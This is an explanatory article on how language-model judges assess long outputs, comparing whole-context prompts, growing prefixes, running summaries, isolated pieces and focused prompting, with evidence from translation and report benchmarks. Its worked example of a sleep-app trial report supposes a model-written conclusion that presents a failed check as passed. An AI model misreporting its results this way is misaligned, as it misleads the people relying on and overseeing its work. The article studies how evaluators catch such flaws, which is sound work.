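# Incremental reveal versus whole-context presentation in automated evaluation of long outputs

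## The two ways of showing a judge a long output

An automated judge is a language model that assesses another system's output. The output may be a research report, a translation, a proof, a novel, or the log of an agent, a model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. When the output is long, the judge can receive the complete text in one prompt and answer once, or receive it in pieces and give a judgment at each piece. The choice affects which errors the judge can find, how often it reports problems in a sound text, and how much the evaluation costs.

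Models took over this work mainly because the alternatives scale badly. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) recounts that human raters long set the standard, but they are slow and expensive and often disagree. Fixed metrics such as BLEU, which scores a translation by its overlap with a reference translation, cost almost nothing to run but work poorly for open-ended writing. A language model can apply written criteria quickly. Developers now use its verdicts to compare models, supply rewards in training and filter training data, so a flaw that the judge regularly misses can go unpenalized in training as well as unreported in a test.

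Human evaluation becomes a worse alternative as outputs get longer. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked three experts to find the decisive mistake in 184 logs of failed agent runs. The experts spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours, a combined average of just under half an hour per log, and were unsure about 15 to 30% of their annotations. The survey *Deep Research* (2025) describes model judges as a mainstream way to evaluate long outputs, and names bias and cost as the two main problems.

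However, most evidence of these judges' reliability comes from short texts. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, measured seven earlier benchmarks for judges and found average output lengths between 94 and 446 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Their own benchmark averages about 9,250 tokens, and its scientific surveys run to nearly 29,000. They argue that long outputs must also be judged on different properties, such as consistency between sections and coverage of several subtopics. No single passage has these properties, so it matters how much of the text the judge sees at once.

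### What the judge returns

Chen and colleagues distinguish between grading one output (pointwise scoring), picking the better of two (pairwise comparison) and ranking a longer list. An author can't learn what to fix from a score or preference alone, so the judge also has to list errors or locate them. In *Same evaluation, more tokens*, Domhan and Zhu (2025) have the judge list errors by quoting each faulty stretch of a translation and labelling it by type and severity. Such a list is easy to convert into a score. *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?* (2026), a study of literary translation, weights minor, major and critical errors at 1, 3 and 5, adds up the weights and divides by the document's length. Zhang and colleagues instead ask the judge to identify the agent responsible for the failure and the step at which it made the decisive mistake.

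Recall and precision measure the quality of an error list. Recall is the share of real errors that the judge finds, and precision is the share of its complaints that identify real errors. If a text has three errors and a judge makes five complaints, two of which each identify a different real error, its recall is two thirds and its precision is 40%.

Recall is easier to measure than precision. Researchers plant known errors in a text and count how many the judge reports. To measure precision, someone has to decide whether each remaining complaint is mistaken or identifies an error that was already in the text. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) used planted errors to measure the recall of automated reviewers of scientific papers, and left precision to later work. But when they put one of the reviewers online, false positives were the largest group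 of comments that users voted down, at 109 of 283. A model labeled the comments, and the researchers spot-checked its labels.

### Whole text or piece by piece

In whole-context presentation, the judge receives the complete output in one prompt and answers once, so it sees any late corrections before deciding. In incremental reveal, the judge receives the output in order, one piece at a time, and judges before seeing the rest. Variants differ in how much of the earlier text the judge can still see.

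With a growing prefix, each prompt holds everything shown so far. *Who Broke the System?* (Xia, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses this variant on agent logs, alongside a judge that sees the whole log, and prints both prompts. Under the whole-log prompt, the judge knows that the final answer was wrong and must identify which agent made the mistake and at which step, choosing an agent even if no mistake is obvious. Under the step-by-step prompt, the judge sees a conversation described as still under way and gives a yes or no about the latest step alone, with a warning against being overly critical. It can answer no at every step. A comparison between the two set-ups therefore mixes the effect of hidden text with the effect of a different question.

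A judge can also read a long output in pieces, using a running summary that it updates as it goes in place of the earlier pieces. OpenAIReview, an open-source reviewer that Nguyen and colleagues tested, checks each passage against the neighbouring passages and a summary of the notation, definitions, equations, assumptions and claims so far. A separate call to the model then adds anything new to the summary. In *What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories?*, Yang and Jin (2025) have a judge read each chapter of a novel with a summary of the earlier chapters and its own reviews and scores of them. The judge then revises the summary, reviews and scores. Because it sees its earlier verdicts, they can influence its later ones, an effect called anchoring.

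The evaluator can also have the judge assess each piece in isolation and then add or average the results. Domhan and Zhu do this with translation segments of one or a few sentences. There are also mixed forms. In another of Yang and Jin's methods, the judge scores each chapter separately but gets a plot summary of the preceding chapters, and the researchers average the scores. Yang and Jin also tried condensing the whole novel into a plot summary, a character analysis and some excerpts, and asking the judge for one verdict on that. The judge then answers once, as in whole-context presentation, but never sees most of the book.

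Focused prompting shows the judge the whole text but asks about only part of it. In Domhan and Zhu's version, Focus Sentence Prompting, each prompt contains the full source document and the full translation but asks about the errors in a single sentence. *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?* uses it as the main metric. Focused prompting is not incremental reveal, since the judge can see everything from the start. It is a useful comparison because incremental reveal changes both the amount of text in view and the size of the question, while focused prompting changes only the question. If a focused judge finds as many errors as one working through isolated pieces, the narrower question probably explains most of the gain. Both methods are forms of decomposed grading, which splits one judgment into many smaller ones, by step, section or claim, and combines them.

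### One report with three flaws

Suppose a model writes a report of 100,000 tokens, in ten sections, on the trial of a sleep-tracking app. The entries in section 4's cost table, 40, 35 and 30, add up to 105, but the printed total is 115. Section 2 lists 120 participants, but the analysis in section 9 covers 210. In section 7, the trial team checks the main analysis with a second method and the check fails, but in the conclusion, section 10, the check is described as having passed.

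The wrong total is a local flaw, an error visible within one piece. The participant count is a structural flaw, an error visible only to a reader who compares distant pieces. Omissions and broken plans are also structural flaws. The sentence about the check is a deceptive flaw, an error accompanied by text that leads the judge to accept it, whether or not anyone intended this. These classes overlap. The conclusion also contradicts section 7, so a judge can catch the false assurance by comparing the two sections, as with the participant count, but the assurance gives the judge a reason not to compare them.

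| Variant | In view when the judge decides | Wrong total | 120 or 210 participants | Failed check presented as passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole context | Complete report | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Growing prefix | Everything up to the current piece | Yes | Yes, once section 9 arrives | Yes, once section 10 arrives |
| Running summary | Current piece and a summary | Yes | Only if the summary kept the 120 | Only if the summary kept the failure |
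| Isolated pieces | Current piece | Yes | No | No |
| Focused prompting | Complete report, with a question about one piece | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A more capable judge would not change any "no" in this table. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) states that no judge can recover a distinction that is not in its input. In one of the paper's examples, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and a system replied that its sources did not allow an answer. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three separate runs. The same judge flagged the reply when it also saw the source passages, one of which quoted a price per square foot. Kumar and colleagues withheld the sources rather than parts of the output, but the same reasoning applies here. A judge that sees only section 9 has no reason to object, because 210 is an ordinary number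 of participants.

Whole-context presentation has the same limit if section 7 never mentions the failure, because nothing in the report would then reveal the problem with its conclusion, however the evaluator arranged the text. The judge would need to be given the trial's raw results or be able to look for them itself, as what You and colleagues call an agentic judge can.

A "yes" means only that the evidence is somewhere in the prompt, and judges tend to lose accuracy as prompts get longer. A judge reading a growing prefix also can't see what comes next. If section 9 explained, two pieces later, that another 90 people had joined in a second wave, the figure of 210 would be correct, and a judge that had objected at first sight would have raised a false alarm that the complete text could have prevented. The order can also help the judge. Here it reads about the failed check before the assurance,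 but it would read the assurance first if that were in an opening summary.

Focused prompting also has a gap that the table does not show. Domhan and Zhu note that it cannot penalise the omission of an entire sentence, because there is no translated sentence to ask about. If the report had left out the app's side effects altogether, asking about each of the fifty pieces it does contain might never reveal the omission.

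### False alarms add up

Judging in pieces gives the judge more chances to be wrong about a sound text. Let f be the chance that it wrongly flags a sound piece, and n the number of pieces. If its errors on different pieces are independent, a sound text gets through without any complaint with chance (1 − f)^n, and the judge wrongly flags it somewhere with chance

1 − (1 − f)^n.

With f at 2% and 50 pieces, this comes to about 64%. Keeping the figure for the whole text at 5% would require an f of about 0.1%. Any variant that asks fifty questions carries this risk, including focused prompting. A whole-context judge answers only once, but it can still make many false complaints in that answer, so researchers have to measure its false-alarm rate rather than assume it equals f.

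Precision also falls. If one of the fifty pieces contains an error and the judge catches such errors 80% of the time, it makes an average of 0.8 correct complaints and 0.98 false ones (49 × 2%) per text. Its precision over many such texts is therefore about 45%.

The formula assumes that a single complaint is enough to fail the text. If the evaluator instead averages scores, as Yang and Jin do with chapters, one mistaken score among fifty shifts the average by only a fiftieth of the error.

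Some judges, including the step-by-step judge of Zhang and colleagues, stop at their first alarm. Such a judge reaches a flaw at piece k only if it has passed all the earlier sound pieces. The chance of this is (1 − f)^(k−1), where f is the chance of a false alarm on a sound piece. If the report is cut into 50 pieces, five to a section, the wrong total might fall in piece 18, the 210 participants in piece 42 and the false assurance in piece 50. If each were the only flaw in the report, a judge with f at 2% would reach it 71%, 44% and 37% of the time, respectively. With all three present, a correct alarm at piece 18 ends the reading, and the two more serious flaws go unexamined. Stopping there is acceptable when looking for the earliest mistake, as Zhang and colleagues do, but it suits a full review badly.

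The 64% figure assumes that the judge's errors at different steps are independent. In *E-valuator*, Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025) treat judging after every step as a sequential hypothesis test and note that a judge's scores at successive steps are generally not independent. The true figure can range from f, or 2%, if the judge always errs on the same few texts, to n times f, here 100%, if it never errs on the same text twice, so the formula gives a reference point rather than a forecast. Sadhuka and colleagues define the false-alarm rate as the chance that the judge flags a successful run at any step, and they control it without assuming independence. They record the highest alarm score in each of a set of runs known to have succeeded, then set the threshold so that only a small, chosen share of successful runs should ever cross it.

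### What each variant costs

For the same fifty pieces of 2,000 tokens, whole-context presentation and isolated pieces each take 100,000 input tokens, leaving aside the instructions and the judge's answers. With a growing prefix, the prompts hold 2,000 tokens, then 4,000, and so on up to 100,000, which adds up to 2.55 million. Focused prompting sends the full text fifty times, for a total of 5 million. Sending each piece with a running summary of 1,000 tokens takes about 150,000, or about 300,000 if a separate call updates the summary.

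Prompt caching reduces the two large figures. The provider stores the model's internal state for the start of a prompt and reuses it when a later prompt begins with exactly the same text. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Prompt caching* lists the price of storing a token as 1.25 times the ordinary input price, and of reusing it as 0.1 times, or as little as 0.025 times on some of the newest models. OpenAI also charges 1.25 times the input price for storage on its recent models, and 0.1 or 0.05 times for reuse.

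If reusing stored tokens costs a tenth of the ordinary price, focused prompting costs as much as 615,000 ordinary tokens, with 125,000 for storing the report and 490,000 for reusing it 49 times. The growing prefix costs as much as 370,000. On Claude Fable 5.2, which has a lower reuse price, storing and reusing the report cuts the input cost of focused prompting from $40 to about $2. A single prompt with the whole text costs $0.80.

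These savings depend on how the evaluator builds and sends the prompts. The question has to come after the report, because a change near the start of a prompt prevents the text after it from matching the stored state. Sending fifty prompts at the same moment saves nothing, because the stored state becomes available only once the first response has begun. Running summaries benefit little, because each update changes text near the start of the next prompt.

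On real agent logs, Zhang and colleagues' step-by-step judge used 87,720 tokens, about five times the 17,106 used by their whole-log judge. Rereading the growing prefix at each of fifty equal steps, through to the end, would take about 25 times as many tokens as reading the whole log once. Stopping at the first alarm probably accounts for much of the difference.

Even with caching, the variants rarely use the same amount of computation. An evaluator could run the whole-context judge six times and pool the answers with the computation needed for one focused pass over the report. An experiment that compares fifty focused questions with a single whole-text answer therefore can't show whether the presentation or the extra computation produced the gain.

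## Whole reports shown at once: how length and position affect the verdict

LongJudgeBench, the long-output benchmark that Chen and colleagues published in June 2026, measures how often a judge agrees with human experts. Every judge in the study receives the texts whole, so the results show how reliable whole-context presentation is, but not whether another protocol would do better.

The benchmark combines six datasets. DeepResearch Bench provides 200 research reports in Chinese, four on each of 50 questions. RealDeepResearch adds 640 reports in Chinese and English, with their tables, figures and layout intact. SurGE has four surveys on each of 41 computer science topics, one written by people and three by AI systems. MA has pairs of medical reviews, and WritingPreferenceBench has pairs of creative texts. VerifyBench contains long worked answers, and the judge only has to say whether the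 final answer is correct. Experts scored the reports, ranked the surveys and chose between the paired texts, and annotators marked the VerifyBench answers right or wrong.

### How LongJudgeBench scores a judge

For every dataset except VerifyBench, Chen and colleagues convert the verdicts into preferences between two texts on the same question. Accuracy on a question is then

pairs on which the judge and the experts agree ÷ all pairs,

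and accuracy on a dataset is the average over its questions. Suppose the experts rank four reports A, B, C, D and the judge ranks them B, A, C, D. Four reports make six pairs, and the judge is wrong only about A and B, so it scores 5/6, or 83%. Where a judge compares two texts directly, it does so once in each order, and the researchers average the results. For VerifyBench, accuracy is the share of answers that the judge labels correctly.

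A judge that gives A and B the same mark is counted wrong on that pair unless the experts also tied them. A failed judgment, where the prompt exceeds the model's limit or the model refuses to answer, also counts as wrong. The tie rule can push a judge below the 50% that guessing would earn on untied pairs. GPT-4o-mini, asked for a mark from 0 to 10, scored only 38% on DeepResearch Bench, yet its marks had a positive rank correlation of 0.28 with the experts'. Frequent ties would explain this, so some of the low scores may come from coarse marking more than from poor judgment.

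### Where rubrics and references help

Chen and colleagues tested seven models as judges. They ran one of them, Qwen3-32B, both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of eight judges. Each judge worked under four conditions: with no guidance, with a rubric (a list of written criteria), with reference material such as a correct answer or an expert's report, and with both a rubric and reference material. The table gives accuracy averaged over the eight judges.

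| Dataset | Mean length of a text (tokens) | No guidance | Rubric | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch Bench | 18,013 | 55% | 71% | 63% |
| RealDeepResearch | 10,131 | 42% | 48% | 42% |
| SurGE, structure | 28,758 | 55% | 62% | 61% |
| SurGE, content | 28,758 | 58% | 49% | 54% |
| WritingPreferenceBench | 3,509 | 58% | 58% | none available |
| VerifyBench | 3,053 | 55% | 55% | 82% |
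| MA | 4,764 | 52% | 48% | 50% |

Only 12 of the 32 combinations of judge and guidance average more than 60%. The best, Qwen3-Max with a reference, reaches 67%. Without guidance, GPT-5.2 averages 46%, seventh among the eight judges, although it is the best of the eight on VerifyBench without a reference answer. Stronger models have come out since, but the pattern suggests that being good at checking answers does not automatically make a model good at ranking reports.

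On DeepResearch Bench, a rubric helped all eight judges and narrowed their range to 69–72%. The experts had scored these reports on comprehensiveness, insight, readability and how well they followed instructions, so the judges probably learned from the explicit criteria what the experts had valued. Scoring several criteria may also have broken some ties.

On the same surveys, a rubric made seven of the eight judges better at ranking structure and all eight worse at ranking content. The two effects differed most for GPT-5.2. Of the 246 pairs of surveys, the rubric raised the number it ranked correctly on structure from 103 to 176 and lowered the number on content from 81 to 50. Its content rankings with the rubric had a rank correlation of −0.34 with the experts'. With a reference as well as the rubric, it ranked only 38 pairs correctly on structure.

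Chen and colleagues do not explain the split. One plausible reason is that a judge can assess much of a survey's structure from its headings and their order. The experts' content ranking covered factual accuracy, coverage and depth, and including accuracy in a criterion doesn't help a judge that can't tell whether the statements are true.

### Length and accuracy in LongJudgeBench

The table offers little evidence that length alone determines a judge's accuracy. On SurGE, where a judge ranks four surveys at once (about 115,000 tokens in total), DeepSeek-V4-Flash got 78% of the content pairs right without guidance. On pairs of medical reviews, which total about 9,500 tokens per pair, the eight judges average close to 50% whatever guidance they have. However, some SurGE comparisons are easy because one of the four surveys comes from a simple baseline system and averages only 2,156 tokens.

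Chen and colleagues also looked for an effect of length within each dataset. They sorted the texts into four equal groups from shortest to longest and measured the accuracy of four judges working without rubrics or references. Accuracy generally fell with length on RealDeepResearch, SurGE and VerifyBench. On DeepResearch Bench it peaked in the second-shortest group, on the medical reviews it showed no consistent trend, and on creative writing some judges did better with longer texts. Even where accuracy fell, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length, since a long worked answer in VerifyBench, for example, may be long because the problem was hard.

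One of their failure cases shows that a judge can miss a major omission even when given the complete text. A user asked how to simulate an external electric field in the chemistry program Gaussian when the orientation of the molecule was uncertain. The response ran to about 12,000 tokens on the program's syntax and other general topics, with only a few sentences on the uncertain orientation. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26 out of 10, while the human score was 5.87. Shorter prompts might not have exposed this structural flaw, because each passage could look competent by itself.

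Accuracy declines more regularly in tests of document question answering. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), it fell by a median of 10.4 percentage points across 26 models when the context grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. Llama 3.3 70B lost 28 points, and one model lost none.

### Position within the prompt

A passage's position in a prompt can matter as much as the prompt's length. In 2023 Liu and colleagues found that models answering questions from a set of documents did best when the relevant information was at the beginning or end, and markedly worse when it was in the middle, a result that became known as "lost in the middle". *Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (2026) summarises a common explanation, which is that models give more weight to tokens at the two ends regardless of their meaning. *Lost in the Middle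 at Birth* (2026) derives the pattern mathematically from the architecture of transformers, the type of network these models use, and concludes that the pattern is present before training starts.

Trained models vary much more than that theory might suggest. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) placed a school mathematics problem in the middle or at the end of up to 64,000 tokens of other text. When the other text consisted of solved problems, MiMo-v2-Flash solved 96% of the problems at the end of the longest prompts and 8% of those in the middle. For three of the four newest models, GLM-5.1, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6, scores at the two positions differed by at most 4 points at that length. When the surrounding problems had no solutions, all four scored 16 to 56 points lower in the middle, depending on the model and the length.

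Each of these figures rests on 50 problems, and the set-up differs from judging because the hidden item was the task itself, surrounded by similar tasks. A model could therefore fail by solving the wrong one. When the task was in the middle, 76% of the five older models' wrong answers matched the answer to a neighbouring problem. An evaluator can avoid this confusion by putting the judge's question in a fixed, clearly marked place. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) also cites research in which position effects became marginal in practical retrieval systems.

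Detecting errors is closer to the judge's work. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, He, Gu and colleagues (2026) planted errors in Chinese financial documents and asked models to list them. Six of nine models did worst on errors in the middle of the document. Qwen3-14B scored 22.7 on errors near the beginning, 13.1 in the middle and 20.6 near the end. GPT-3.5-turbo, though, did best in the middle. The researchers did not move the same error from place to place, so differences between the errors could explain part of the pattern.

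An evaluator that is weaker at judging the middle of a report would miss more errors if errors cluster there. *Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that contradictions in long AI-written stories tend to appear around the middle.

When a judge compares two texts in one prompt, their order also affects the verdict. In LongJudgeBench, swapping the order of the medical reviews made GPT-5.2's verdicts inconsistent on 56% of pairs and Kimi-K2.6's on 23%.

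### Three ways to miss a flaw

The report on the sleep-tracking app lists 120 participants in section 2 but analyses 210 in section 9. A judge that sees the whole report can miss this mismatch because it never notices the 120. It may also be able to quote both figures but fail to compare them. Or it may be able to spot the mismatch but end its answer after reporting another error, the wrong total in section 4.

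The position effects are the main evidence for retrieval failures. Zhang, Huang and colleagues checked this further with 8,000-token prompts, leaving the problem in the middle and adding a second copy at the end. In all nine models, accuracy returned to within 4 points of its level for problems placed at the end, so the models could solve the problem once they attended to it.

A model can also fail to use a passage that it can retrieve. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) put up to 30,000 tokens of irrelevant text between the facts of a problem and the question. At that length, Llama-3.1-8B could still recite the facts and question word for word for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems, but its accuracy dropped by 24%. Performance fell even when the filler was blank space. The models are old and some are small, and GPT-4o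 lost only about a point on the same multiple-choice test with 30,000 tokens of blank space. The study also kept all the facts together, so it didn't test whether a model compares two distant passages.

Detecting contradictions is a more direct test of comparison. In *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems* (2025), models detected contradictions between two documents far more easily than contradictions within one document, where accuracy ranged from 0.6% to 46%. Similarly, in a study by He and colleagues, Qwen3-14B found 50% of general errors, such as impossible dates, but only 23% of reasoning errors, which include conflicting statements and faulty calculations. These results are consistent with models failing to compare statements, but the models may instead have failed to retrieve one of the two statements. Human readers also struggled to notice contradictions that were far apart, according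 to psychological research cited in *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (2026).

An experiment that tests whether judges stop listing flaws too soon has to hold the length of the text fixed. *Beyond Single Bugs* (Pushkar, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) used a model to plant one, three, five or nine security flaws in code files of 7,500 to 10,000 tokens. In C files, Llama-3.3-70B found 94% of the flaws when there was one per file and 46% when there were nine, with almost no false reports in either case. Part of the drop could come from flaws that the planting model failed to insert. In Python files, however, the same judge's recall rose from 51% to 59%.

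In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models a short list of numbers instead of a long text, along with a rule such as "divisible by 3". Qwen2.5-72B made no errors when it judged the numbers one at a time. When it had to list every number that qualified, its F1 was 0.79 (F1 combines precision and recall, and is 1 only when both are perfect). On a similar task with words, letting GPT-5.1 reason before answering cut the gap between judging and listing from 0.26 to 0.01. Reasoning helped less reliably when the model had to write tests for a program, where no short rule defines what is acceptable. Finding the flaws in a report is probably more like writing those tests.

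In *FLAWS*, a more realistic test, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) planted one serious error in each research paper and let the judge name up to ten suspicious passages in order of importance. GPT-5 found the error with its first choice 9% of the time and within ten choices 39% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro barely improved after its fourth choice, which is consistent with its shorter lists.

A longer list of reported errors is not always better, though. In *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026), telling GPT-5.4 how many errors a passage contained raised its score for reporting the right number of errors from 0.58 to 0.99, but its score for identifying them stayed at 0.20.

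### Whether to split the text

When judges do badly on long texts, splitting the texts helps only if length causes the failures. Longer texts often differ in other ways, such as having more errors, contradictions that are further apart or harder subject matter. Judges report fewer errors on longer translations, and their accuracy on agent logs varies with length, but neither observation shows whether length or one of these other differences is the cause.

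Comparing results on the financial documents by length can be misleading. The best F1 was 60% on industry research reports, which are short, and less than 10% on bond prospectuses, which are among the longest documents. But He and colleagues planted different errors in different kinds of document. Research reports received more wrong calculations and inconsistent dates, while contracts and legal texts received more conflicting clauses and wrong legal references. Sclar, Tsvetkov and Ahuja (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, likewise found that models got worse at detecting plot holes as stories got longer, but longer stories also give the judge more events to check for consistency.

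He and colleagues compared whole-document prompts with isolated pieces, using three small open models, two of which they ran both with and without reasoning. Their table and text disagree about which wording of the split prompts gave which result, so the safest comparison is between the best average for each method, an F1 of 30.6% for whole documents and 28.9% for pieces. Splitting raised recall slightly, from 28.5% to 29.4%, and lowered precision from 36.9% to 32.2%. The researchers had deliberately spread many of the errors across distant paragraphs, so a model that saw only one piece at a time couldn't detect them. Splitting may therefore have helped the models find local flaws but offset that gain by making them miss structural ones. This comparison does not report the two types separately.

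In another test, the judges saw the whole document but were asked about one type of error at a time. Recall rose from 28.5% to 36.7%, so they had been missing errors that they could find even with the full text in view. Precision fell from 36.9% to 15.8%, since asking many questions about mostly sound material can produce more false alarms.

Rereading the whole text can also have a large effect. In *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, Son, Hong and colleagues (2025) gave models published papers containing errors that their authors had acknowledged. OpenAI's o3 found 18% of the errors in one reading and 38% in at least one of four readings. If four prompts about separate pieces of a text produce a similar gain, the extra attempts alone could explain it. Extra readings also produce more false complaints, since only 6% of o3's complaints matched an acknowledged error.

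Cutting material to shorten the prompt is riskier still. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) points out that a middle section that is hard to use may still contain the answer. Du and colleagues instead had the model recite the relevant evidence from the full text, then answer from a new, shorter prompt with that evidence next to the question. This improved GPT-4o by up to 4% on a set of long-context tests. A judge could do the same with the participant numbers, quoting the 120 and the 210 before deciding whether they agree.

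The best remedy therefore depends on why the judge missed the flaw. Splitting the report into smaller pieces can help if the judge overlooks a wrong total in the middle. Splitting makes things worse if the judge fails to compare two sections, unless the relevant part of the earlier section stays visible. If the judge stops listing flaws too soon, the evaluator can ask more questions about the complete report.

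## Marking errors in long translations

In 2025, Domhan and Zhu used translations to test a way of asking more questions about the complete text. Their judges read the same translations in smaller or larger portions, so differences in content can't explain the results.

The translations came from the 2024 round of WMT, an annual machine translation competition, and covered English to German, English to Spanish and Japanese to Chinese. A segment, the smallest portion, is one or a few sentences long. Domhan and Zhu joined the segments back into documents, then combined random documents into groups of five. Source and translation together average 103 tokens per segment, 507 per document and 2,713 per group of five.

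### How the judge marks errors

WMT's human annotators had marked the errors by category and severity under the Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) scheme. The standard formula deducts 5 points for a major error, 1 for a minor error and 0.1 for a punctuation error, so a translation with two major and three minor errors loses 13 points.

The judge gets the same task through GEMBA-MQM, a prompt that Kocmi and Federmann published in 2023. It lists the categories and severities, shows three short worked examples, and gives the source and the translation. In one example, a Czech translation of a news sentence about nuclear talks, the sample answer marks a repeated "in Vienna" as a major addition and the loss of "stop-start" as a major omission. The quotation for the omission is empty because there is no faulty text to quote. Domhan and Zhu added a request to explain each error, which made Claude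 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o better at ranking translation systems.

To measure that ranking, the researchers add up each system's penalties and compare the resulting order with the order from the human annotations. System-ranking accuracy is the share of system pairs that are in the same order in both rankings. A judge can do well on this measure and still miss many errors, as long as it misses them about equally often for every system.

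### Longer inputs, shorter lists

The six judges were Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, two sizes of Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-V3, all of them old by now. They generally reported fewer errors per document as the portions grew. Domhan and Zhu give the running time and the errors reported per second for two of the judges, and multiplying these gives a rough total. When the judges went from single documents to groups of five, the total fell from about 64,000 errors to 23,000 for Qwen2.5-32B and from about 73,000 to 37,000 for DeepSeek-V3.

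Ranking accuracy did not always fall when models reported fewer errors. DeepSeek-V3's dropped from 82.0% to 72.6%, but Qwen2.5-32B's stayed at about 72% even though it reported almost two thirds fewer errors. Someone correcting the translation would notice the difference, though someone who only wants to know which system is better might not.

Domhan and Zhu suspect that the judges stop early because models rarely encounter long answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers averaged about 300 tokens when it marked a whole English–German document at once, but totaled about 1,000 tokens per document when it marked the same documents segment by segment. In a large collection of ordinary chat conversations, 99% of the models' replies were shorter than 516 tokens, so a full list of errors for one document would be an unusually long reply.

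These figures alone can't settle the question, since a judge that misses errors for any other reason will also write a shorter answer. *When Do Agents Help?* (2026) describes a similar loss in a task that requires a long answer. Models had to match passages of classical texts with their English translations and reproduce the entire English text. A single call recovered 71.5% of the matches on whole documents and about 93.5% on chunks of about 850 words. One request used all 65,536 of its allowed output tokens. However, the input grew along with the output there too, so separating their effects requires an experiment with a long input and a short answer.

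### Asking about one sentence at a time

In focused prompting, the evaluator sends one prompt for each sentence of the translation. Each prompt contains the full source and translation, followed by the sentence to be judged. The evaluator then pools the lists of errors and adds up the penalties.

The evaluator does not have to match source sentences to translated ones, because the judge finds the matching passage itself. This is useful when a system translates a whole document at once and merges or splits sentences. If the same sentence occurs twice, though, the prompt may need a label or surrounding text to identify the right one.

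The table compares focused prompting with the ordinary GEMBA prompt. Both used three worked examples.

| Judge | Prompt | Text in view | Ranking accuracy | Errors reported (approx.) | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | GEMBA | 1 document | 72.1% | 64,000 | 29 min |
| Qwen2.5-32B | GEMBA | 5 documents | 72.6% | 23,000 | 13 min |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Focused | 1 document | 80.6% | 120,000 | 58 min |
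| Qwen2.5-32B | Focused | 5 documents | 82.3% | 116,000 | 58 min |
| DeepSeek-V3 | GEMBA | 1 document | 82.0% | 73,000 | 63 min |
| DeepSeek-V3 | GEMBA | 5 documents | 72.6% | 37,000 | 46 min |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Focused | 1 document | 85.0% | 148,000 | 151 min |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Focused | 5 documents | 86.6% | 142,000 | 156 min |

With five documents in the prompt, the focused judges reported almost as many errors as with one. The ordinary judges, given the same text, reported a quarter as many or fewer. So at this length, most of the loss comes from the breadth of the question and little from the amount of text in the prompt. That fits the answer-length explanation, but a focused question also points the judge to a particular place in the text, which could help it notice an error there. The result may not hold for a 100,000-token report, where the judge could also have trouble using the context.

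Some of the additional errors could be false alarms, so Domhan and Zhu measured the character-level overlap between the judge's marks and the human marks. On long inputs, focused prompting raised the F1 for this overlap, so at least some of the extra marks were in the right places.

Raw error counts are a poor measure of quality when the judges differ. In *AfriScience-MT* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite judged the same document-level translations. Their fluency scores correlated at 0.84, but Gemini counted 7 to 11 times as many errors, depending on the type. The two judges' counts of lexical and grammatical errors were negatively correlated. Domhan and Zhu accordingly compare only counts from the same judge.

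### Does the surrounding text help?

Focused prompting takes more compute than judging isolated pieces, so seeing the rest of the document should improve its results. Domhan and Zhu also ranked their judges against the metrics submitted to WMT, apparently showing them only one segment at a time. In that setting, focused prompting reached 81.4% with DeepSeek-V3 and 77.8% with Qwen2.5-32B, about three points below the results with a document in view.

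That is weak evidence that context helps. Accuracy rose by another 1.6 or 1.7 points going from one document to five, even though the four added documents were unrelated to the sentence being judged. A gain of three points could therefore be partly chance.

*NVIDIA-NeMo's WMT 2025 Metrics Shared Task Submission* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compared scoring a translation sentence by sentence with scoring the whole document at once. The first method aligned the source and translation sentences and scored each pair with MetricX, a model trained on human ratings. The second gave the whole document to Qwen3-14B with a GEMBA-style prompt. On documents from WMT 2023, Qwen3-14B's scores had a rank correlation of 0.425 with the human scores, against 0.282 for the sentence-by-sentence method. On single segments, MetricX did slightly better, at 0.387 against 0.356 for Qwen3-14B.

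Splitting a text therefore doesn't guarantee better scores. But the two methods used different models, and the one that split the text depended on automatic alignment, so the result is weak evidence of how the same judge would do under the two protocols. The documents were also short, with source texts averaging 449 to 1,719 characters depending on the language pair.

### Running time and repeated attempts

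On groups of five documents, focused prompting took 4.5 times as long as the ordinary prompt with Qwen2.5-32B and 3.4 times as long with DeepSeek-V3, but no longer per reported error. Models spend most of their running time writing the answer, and the focused judges reported more errors.

Putting five documents in each prompt instead of one hardly changed the running time of focused prompting. Prompt caching probably helped, since all the prompts about a document are the same up to the sentence in question.

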